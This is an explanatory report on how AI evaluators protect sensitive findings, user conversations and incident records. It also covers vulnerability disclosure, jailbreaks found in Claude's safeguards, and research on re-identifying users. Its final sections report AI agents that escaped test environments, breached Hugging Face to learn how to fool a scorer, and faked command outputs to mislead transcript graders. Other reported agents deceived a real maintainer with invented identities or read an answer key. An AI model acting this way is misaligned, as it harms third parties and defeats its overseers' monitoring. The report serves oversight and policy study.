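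VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. This suggests that the published flaws have done little damage so far, but it is not evidence of what a thief could do with the unpublished ones, which are the flaws an evaluator has to protect.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to having to take Anthropic's word for its findings and called the company's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic's ledger partly answers this objection. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details, which nobody can feasibly turn back into the original text. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. An outside evaluator could use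 the same method to prove that it had recorded a finding by a certain date. But a hash can't show that a flaw is real, so someone still has to check it.

### Passing jailbreaks to developers

*Anthropic Enhances AI Security Through Collaboration with US and UK Institutes* (Zhang, 2025) relays Anthropic's account of tests by the American and British government institutes, CAISI and AISI. The institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against jailbreaks, and found them vulnerable to prompt injection and to sophisticated ways of disguising a request. Anthropic fixed the flaws they reported and restructured the safeguards to prevent similar ones.

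That restructuring shows why a jailbreak can stay sensitive after the developer has blocked it. The example an evaluator reports may be one of many that exploit the same weakness, and an attacker who read the report could look for the others. Evaluators also have to keep a working example for a while to test the repair. With software, they can usually delete their copy once the owner has confirmed the patch and published the details. Jailbreaks never reach that point, so there is no reliable repair time to use in the formula for unpatched flaws.

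The account comes from Anthropic, the developer, which had an interest in showing that the partnership worked. It is good evidence that findings reached the company and led to changes, but much weaker evidence that the new safeguards stop other attacks.

Reporting a flaw to one developer also doesn't alert other developers whose models share it. Anthropic's undated proposal *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for developers to tell one another about significant risks and the measures against them. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and his co-authors proposed a broader system for general-purpose AI, in which outsiders would report flaws and developers would report what they had done about them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quotes Longpre's view that the infrastructure for finding and fixing flaws at AI companies lags far behind that of cybersecurity.

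*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes how such a system could direct reports to the right people. Evaluators would fill in a standard form, and a coordination centre would tag each report with the models and kinds of harm involved. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports that affect cybersecurity. This would solve the problem of flaws shared by several developers, but the centre would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, so it would need at least as much protection as any evaluator reporting to it.

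### Publish early or wait?

Early publication lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected feature, and gives the owner a reason to hurry. As examples of its own success, Project Zero (2019) reported that one vendor's response time had improved by 40% over seven years and that another vendor had doubled the regularity of its security updates. However, *SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models find software flaws, sampled 1,417 advisories and found that the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Deadlines may have kept vendors from taking longer, but they didn't make this process faster.

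Secrecy protects users only until attackers find the same flaw themselves. Anthropic believes this protection is weakening. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, it reports that flaws are being rediscovered more often and warns that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. VulnCheck's count of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which fits this claim, though a jump this sudden may partly reflect a change in how Anthropic labels its findings.

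Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that defenders should assume they will exploit it immediately. *SoK*, however, did not find that the time between disclosure and attack had noticeably shortened. Its data comes from a US government catalogue that lists a flaw only when there is reliable evidence of an attack, so it may miss attacks that went unnoticed. Google's assumption is sensible for planning, but it isn't an established fact.

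Shorter disclosure deadlines reduce the number of secret flaws, but not necessarily the number of unpatched ones. Suppose an evaluator finds 20 flaws a week, and each takes 90 days to fix. If it publishes each flaw after 30 days, it holds 86 secret flaws instead of 257, which makes its files a less valuable target. But the other 171 are still unpatched, and now anyone can read about them. The shorter deadline helps users only if the owners fix flaws faster.

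Some software owners can speed up their fixes more easily than others. *SoK* found that Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix outside reports in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for those that named an AI system as the finder. But maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports outsiders sent in bulk, a problem that predates language models. ITPro quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Vendors warned Google that a deadline they couldn't meet might lead them to stop trying, or to fix Google's reports ahead of more serious ones, so Google is shortening its deadline in stages.

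Developers set different disclosure timelines. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI left its timelines open-ended by default but reserved the right to publish. Anthropic gives owners less time for serious flaws than for minor ones. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find a flaw. She is right about the likelihood, but severity is still a good way for an evaluator with limited staff to decide which reports to send first.

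For an outside evaluator, a fixed deadline with room for exceptions is probably the best choice. Without one, an owner can leave the evaluator holding a dangerous secret indefinitely. Exceptions are necessary because some repairs involve many companies. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, but it had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines. An evaluator can also name the product and the date of its report without giving any details, which puts some pressure on the owner and tells an attacker much less than publishing the details would.

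This reasoning doesn't fully apply to jailbreaks. Users can't patch someone else's model, so publishing a jailbreak's exact wording mainly helps people who want to misuse the model. An evaluator can warn the public by describing the kind of harm and how often the attack succeeded, and share the wording only with the affected developers.

A government evaluator may have another reason to keep a flaw secret. An intelligence service can use an unpatched flaw to break into an adversary's computers, and loses that ability when the owner fixes it. But keeping the flaw secret leaves the government's own citizens exposed, and the adversary becomes more likely to find it too as models rediscover flaws more often. The institutes' work with Anthropic shows that they pass on at least some findings, but it can't show whether a government has kept others back, because a government would not announce those.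 A software owner would have more reason to trust a government evaluator that published its rules for such decisions and let someone outside the intelligence services check them.

### Legal protection for researchers

Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in many countries, and a developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. A contracted evaluator has the developer's permission to attack its model, but that permission doesn't cover other people's systems, which a model may attack during a test without being asked. Anthropic limits its own searches for vulnerabilities to open-source software and closed software it is authorised to examine.

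Researchers without a contract depend on a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow certain rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that developers extend this protection to people who test AI systems. Without it, someone who finds a jailbreak by chance may decide that reporting it is too risky, and the developer never learns of the flaw.

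Existing disclosure policies don't always cover flaws in models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' policies, found that these flaws were less consistently in scope, with figures of 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction (copying a model through its answers). A researcher whose finding is out of scope can't be sure that the company's promises apply.

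The promises may also come with limits on publication. Anthropic welcomes good-faith research in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, and it supports researchers' right to publish in its terms on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. But in those terms it also asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may. The request itself includes no deadline for Anthropic's reply, although the terms also refer researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. Anthropic will soon give other software owners 30 days to fix a serious flaw, and a similar limit on its own replies would be fairer to outside researchers.

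A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, not a public prosecutor or the owner of another system that the researcher reached during the test. A researcher who wants to test a jailbreak on four companies' models needs permission from all four.

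## How does user data reach evaluators, and can it be made anonymous?

A leaked medical history can't be made private again, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the fix. Outside evaluators rarely see users' conversations with AI models today, but they have good reasons to ask for them because real conversations reveal behaviour that invented tests miss.

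### Why real conversations make better tests

Evaluators usually write their own prompts or choose ones that are likely to make a model misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that such prompts cover too few uses, give a skewed picture of model behaviour and often look like tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that when a model recognises a test, the result may not reflect how it really behaves. Apollo Research (2026) lists several models that speculated during evaluations about whether they were being tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

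In OpenAI's alternative, software cuts off an old conversation after one of the user's messages, the new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details, then compared their predictions with the models' behaviour after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which covers only that kind of misbehaviour. The method would also have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 tended to use web search as a calculator.

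The method was less good at predicting exact rates. GPT-5.4 showed the calculator habit 21 times as often as predicted, and across all categories the forecasts did not beat assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Outside evaluators would still gain a lot from running such a test, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that developers usually cannot share private conversations with them.

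### How personal data reaches an evaluator

Personal data can still reach people who test AI systems in several ways:

- Samples of production traffic are ordinary conversations from a product in use. Contractors see more of these than independent evaluators do. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects may access certain personal information.
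- Flagged conversations are those that a developer's filters have marked as possibly harmful. An evaluator needs them to check whether the filters work. Many will concern suicide, abuse or crime, and some of the users will have done nothing wrong.
- Monitoring records show how a developer's employees use AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risks from AI agents working inside four developers. An evaluator who wants to know whether a company would notice a misbehaving agent may ask for its logs, which can include employees' messages. OpenAI's embedded assessors, whose work covers its monitoring systems, have a secure on-site environment for such tasks.
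- Training data comes largely from the web and can contain names, addresses and private details that somebody once posted.
- Evaluators also collect personal data in their own research. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, and METR's *Privacy Notice* (2026) covers data from its contractors and from people who fill in its research forms.

Incident records can add data about the people an AI system has harmed.

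### What people tell chatbots

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories donated by paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. People who agree to donate their histories may be less private than others, so the share could differ among ordinary users.

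Users ask about symptoms, draft letters about disputes at work and discuss their religion. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures even in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to publish. However, Garimella found in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that about 65% of the memories ChatGPT stores about its users contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit.

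Programmers may also paste in their employer's source code, sometimes with a password in it. A thief can use the password without knowing who wrote the message, so making the conversation anonymous doesn't protect the password. An evaluator should find and delete passwords and access keys before storing any conversations.

### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a conversation shows that the user has a chronic illness that affects 1 in 200 people, does a job that 1 in 50 people do, and has a hobby that 1 in 100 people share. If the three traits are independent, the share of people with all of them is

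1/200 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

In a city of a million people, those three traits together describe one person on average. In a country of 60 million they describe about 60 people, and a fourth trait shared by 1 in 60 would narrow that to one. Traits often go together, and when they do, more people fit the description than this calculation suggests. An attacker also has to find the traits somewhere else with a name attached, but people often post about their jobs and hobbies, and those two traits alone would narrow the million to 200.

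Software that removes names, addresses and phone numbers would leave all three traits in place. OpenAI's filter for Project Lily has this weakness. According to International Business Times, the company admitted to the news site 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information", particularly in short conversations. Reviewers also see a summary of the user's earlier conversations. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that this summary may include a location. Such a summary makes identification easier because it brings together traits that the user mentioned weeks apart.

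A model can also infer traits that the user never stated. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users described themselves, then had Llama 3.3, an openly available model, guess the traits of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Its mistakes followed stereotypes, and it labeled half the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects. It guessed the wrong age group for every user aged 45 or over. An attacker who relied on such guesses would expose some users and blame other people for conversations they never had.

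### How often re-identification works

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they used AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews with scientists who mentioned published work and had a language model search the web for the publications. The model found the right ones for six interviews, including a single-author thesis or dissertation. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used a more elaborate method on the same collection and identified nine of 33 scientists.

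Anthropic told Li that the participants had consented to having their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the AI interviewer had assured participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. An evaluator that interviews people for its own research can easily make the same mistake, so it should tell participants that removing their names may not hide who they are.

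Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 interviews and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number of identifiable people could be higher, since Wen and Li had no participant list to check for missed matches.

To get around this problem, they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their lives. The best models named the right person in about 48% of cases. That is far too high an estimate for ordinary users, few of whom have that much information about themselves online. The redaction results are more useful because they compare the same interviews before and after redaction. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify and masked the names of people, places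 and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but it might also change the behaviour an evaluator wants to study.

An attacker who already has some of a user's conversations can look for others by the same person. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, turned each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looked for the closest match among older conversations by known users. They set the matching threshold so that it wrongly linked no more than 10% of strangers to a known user. At that setting, they correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of WildChat users. Rewriting the messages to hide personal style did little to prevent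 these links.

An attacker would need to check these matches, because among 1,000 known WildChat users and 1,000 strangers, the method might correctly link 100 people and wrongly link another 100. The attacker would also need a store of conversations with names attached, which a developer has but someone who steals an evaluator's files normally would not.

Evaluators can also identify people by accident when they use AI models to grade transcripts. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models an anonymous record, a second source that contained names, and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 connected the record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to identify anyone. In another experiment, an agent with web search correctly named ten people from 40 of the search histories AOL released in 2006. Ko and colleagues had chosen histories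 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, so a random sample would have produced fewer identifications. A grading model should therefore have no web access and no other records about the same people.

Together, the studies show that an evaluator cannot tell in advance which users can be identified from one conversation, so it should protect conversations without names almost as carefully as those with names. The studies do not show that most users can be identified this way.

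### What the alternatives lose

A developer can give the evaluator totals instead of conversations, such as how often a model encouraged self-harm in a month. The evaluator then has to accept the developer's categories and grading, and a total can't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to count. Very small totals can also identify someone. If a report on a company with 30 employees says that one of them asked about treatment for alcoholism, colleagues may guess who it was. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share. A summary would give the evaluator more detail than a total, but the evaluator could not check it without seeing some of the originals.

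Artificial conversations can be very realistic. Wen and Li showed participants a mixture of real and artificial interviews, and the participants labelled 49.3% correctly, no better than guessing. But the artificial interviews described real people, so models could identify those people. Conversations between invented people avoid that danger, but they cover only situations that a person imagined or a model generated.

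Evaluators can also use conversations that people have agreed to make public. Sheahan and Carroll repeated OpenAI's method with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones. Errors were about 37 times larger for problems typical of AI agents, such as lying about the use of tools, than for other problems. People rarely used agents when these conversations took place. Even public conversations need care, since Pham and colleagues could link some of the WildChat ones to the people who wrote them.

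### The EleutherAI and OpenMined project

The evaluator can also send its question to the data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenMined, a foundation that develops privacy software, tried this on a training dataset that EleutherAI kept on its own machines. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* gives the aim as finding out whether an evaluator could check the data for dangerous biological knowledge without being able to read it. They used OpenMined's program PySyft, which works as follows:

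1. The evaluator receives mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents.
2. The evaluator writes code for its query and tests it on the mock data.
3. The data's owner reads the code and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The owner's machines run the approved code on the real data.
5. The owner inspects the results and decides what to release.

The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, including some that AISI had supplied because they contained a lot of sensitive biological information. The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

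| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search answered the question by showing that the dataset contained all three agents. It also missed many relevant documents, and the evaluator could not see why because it received only a summary. EleutherAI could look at the documents, and found that many of those missed concerned products and laboratory reagents. An evaluator with that information could have improved the search. The project could calculate the percentages in the table only because it knew in advance which documents were relevant. In a real test, perhaps neither side would know how much the search had missed.

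Another weakness, which EleutherAI acknowledges, is that the evaluator needs a way to confirm that its code ran unchanged on the promised data. The owner also learns what the evaluator is looking for by reading the query. The owner's review has to catch any code that copies private text into the results.

The same method would work for user conversations if the evaluator knew exactly what to ask, such as how often a model told people to stop taking their medicine. It would work less well for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour, which usually requires somebody to read examples.

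### Duties under data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. Data counts as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time involved. Li's attempts to identify interviewees cost 50 cents and took four minutes each, so it is hard to argue that deleting names is enough to make a detailed interview anonymous. If the data is not anonymous, the GDPR imposes several duties.

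Purpose limitation means that an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. A developer that collected conversations to run a chatbot has to establish that sharing them for a safety test is allowed. The law is less strict about scientific research, provided that suitable safeguards are in place.

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. How many conversations an evaluator needs depends on the question. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in about 3 of every 100,000. An evaluator looking for something that rare can justify a large sample, but one checking a filter's decisions may need only a few hundred conversations. Neither usually needs account names or payment details.

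The GDPR also distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which handles it on a controller's instructions. A contractor that rates chats by the developer's rules is normally a processor. An independent evaluator that chooses its own questions and methods is probably a controller, alone or jointly with the developer. As a controller, it needs its own legal basis for using the data and is accountable to the people the data is about. If it loses the data, it normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, whereas a processor has to tell the controller without undue delay. The contract should settle these roles before the developer shares any data, though what the parties do counts for more than what the contract calls them.

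### Leaks and court orders so far

In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for programmers. The data included some customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but not their chats.

Mink (2025) reported in *OpenAI's big privacy problem* that a court ordered OpenAI to keep millions of conversations, including ones that users had deleted, in the New York Times's copyright case against the company. A court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected to the newspaper's demand in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

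Both cases could happen to an evaluator, although neither involved one. Evaluators have suppliers too, and a court could demand the conversations they store or forbid them to delete any. An evaluator that has already deleted what it no longer needs has less data at risk in either situation.

There appears to be no public case of an outside evaluator leaking user data. METR (2026) describes two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up METR's credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. This record is only mildly reassuring, because few outside evaluators have held users' conversations. A leak might also not become public, since the GDPR generally requires a controller to tell the affected people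 only when the risk to them is high.

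## What do incident records contain, and can the tested model itself expose secrets?

An AI system under test can itself cause a leak, as happened in July 2026 during a hacking test at OpenAI. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task on their own, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the same month, AISI and the testing company Irregular each discovered that models in their own tests had acted against real people or websites.

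Cases like these leave an incident record, which consists of the logs, transcripts and reports that document harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system. Investigators need the record to work out what happened, but an attacker could use parts of it to reproduce the behaviour.

### What the Hugging Face record holds

Two accounts of the breach appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other came from two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group: Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did and why. Between them, the two reports show how many kinds of sensitive material one incident can produce:

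- Transcripts and messages: OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.
- The model's reasoning: all of those transcripts included the raw chain of thought.
- Working credentials: the agents collected access keys belonging to 14 Hugging Face accounts, then others for the company's cloud storage, private network and staff messaging.
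- Attack steps: the agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and shared the code that exploited them.
- Victims' names and data: the agents copied private files, and they misused an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".
- The developer's internal communications: on 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

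Credentials are the most dangerous items on the list for the first few hours, but also the easiest to make harmless, because their owner can cancel them. They also helped identify who was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company had announced on 16 July without knowing the culprit. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. If an investigator had deleted every credential on sight, that link would have been lost unless they had kept a hash of each one. Two companies can compare hashes without either storing a working key.

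### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests and gave the agents no direct internet access. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

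Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of the 198 discovered it could leave notes in Artifactory for other agents to read. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them joined this improvised message board by 13 July, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

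The agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July one of them found the Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they eventually downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym.

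OpenAI had plenty of warning, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Agents began leaving one another notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity that month. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded Artifactory, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the hacking tests two days later. OpenAI reported that the people running its incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

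### Answers or the scorer?

Early accounts said the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. Hugging Face's investigators thought so too, after reconstructing about 17,600 of the agents' actions. OpenAI still said in its August report that the agents were trying to find the solutions online.

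Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find records of other ExploitGym runs. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out from the published ExploitGym paper how the test generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answers. But the paper also convinced them that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They hoped the records would show how this scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had.

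METR's explanation is better supported because it draws on the agents' reasoning and messages. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers, where a search for answers and a search for clues about the scorer would look much the same. METR's explanation doesn't fit every agent equally well, though. The search for credentials seems to have begun when one agent sought a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, simply because it might contain something useful. The investigators also claim only that the scorer mattered more than the answers, so some agents may still have been looking for answers.

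The finding widens the list of things a model may try to steal from an evaluator. Protecting the answer key alone would not have been enough, because these agents also sought the scoring code and the transcripts of earlier tests, which an evaluator might store much less carefully.

### How the investigators got the records

The three investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

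OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their draft reports that this selection was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. If the work had ended after two days, its conclusions would have rested on a small sample chosen by the company under investigation.

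Their access was still limited. OpenAI had locked away the main model, so they could not question it or reproduce its behaviour. They could ask for more data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's response. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The rest was missing partly because some test machines had been reset and lost recent history.

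Some of the agents, believing that a scorer would read their transcripts, also developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case they found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI's report says that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements may be true if OpenAI means that nobody altered a log afterward, since a log can accurately record a command's output and still mislead if the agent faked that output. Either way, an evaluator should not treat a transcript as reliable evidence when the model could tamper with the machine that produced it.

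The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators did not notice the model lying outright, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had.

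OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. The rest are paraphrased and labeled as such. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

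Before the investigation began, METR had proposed a much broader one. According to The Decoder, investigators would also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. They would need training data and internal plans as well as transcripts, so a better investigation also gives outsiders more of the developer's secrets.

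### Four interests in one record

People want different things from an incident record, and these often conflict.

JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had to know exactly how the agents got through so that it could fix the flaws. OpenAI reported the first of these to JFrog on 6 July. OpenAI also needed the transcripts to find out what in the training had encouraged the behaviour.

Victims usually want less detail. OpenAI withheld the name of Organization 1, and AISI did not name the people its agents had targeted. Withholding names protects victims less when the events took place in public, because someone who knows roughly what happened may be able to search for it.

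One reason to withhold attack steps, at least until the software's owners have fixed the flaws, is to prevent imitation. OpenAI expects criminals to copy the method of setting many cooperating agents on one target. Models can also learn from published details, as the agents did when they got their ideas about both the flags and the scorer from a paper.

Victims and prosecutors want incident records kept and disclosed, while a company that may be liable for damages has a motive to write down less. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

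On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had made 27 of them public by the time of the suit, so the public knows almost nothing about more than 50 others.

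Bonta argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the extent of the problem. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices in question, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to its detailed published reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

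A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI's report describes it as a prototype for internal use only. Only OpenAI's records could show which description is correct.

An evaluator that holds part of such a record has to rethink its usual practice of deleting what it no longer needs. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* explains that American organisations may have to preserve relevant logs once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A court can penalise them if they fail to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and it is permanently lost. The evaluator could keep one complete copy under strict control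 and do its daily work on a second copy with the credentials and victims' data removed. That would satisfy the court and leave much less sensitive material on analysts' computers for a thief to find.

Publicity and lawsuits could also make developers less willing to let investigators in. Wijk and colleagues admit that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is useful to readers, but it also shows that the most detailed independent account of the breach comes from people who wanted OpenAI to invite outsiders back.

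### The evaluators' own incidents

AISI's incident came from a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

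The figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for using the accounts it had set up, and later agents followed the instructions. OpenAI (2026) adds that another lab's agent left an access token exposed for GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and that GPT-5.6 Sol used the token.

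It is unclear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which one agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". But the same agent seems to have decided that the developers it was deceiving were part of the test.

AISI had left the internet connection open on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Irregular's environment was supposed to be cut off, and the models were told that it was, but a configuration mistake left it connected. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, then found and used the credentials for running it. According to OpenAI, Irregular found no effects beyond that site's data, though its audit was still going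 on in early August.

ComplexDiscovery reports that environments run by Irregular were also involved in incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached outside systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed. The newest model in the review stopped after identifying the system it had reached as real.

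A fourth evaluator, the American firm Frontier Security, had blocked most of the web but let agents install software from a list of allowed sites. The list included GitHub, where the test was stored. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 downloaded the test and read the answer key. This made the score as meaningless as contamination would have, even though the model had not trained on the answers.

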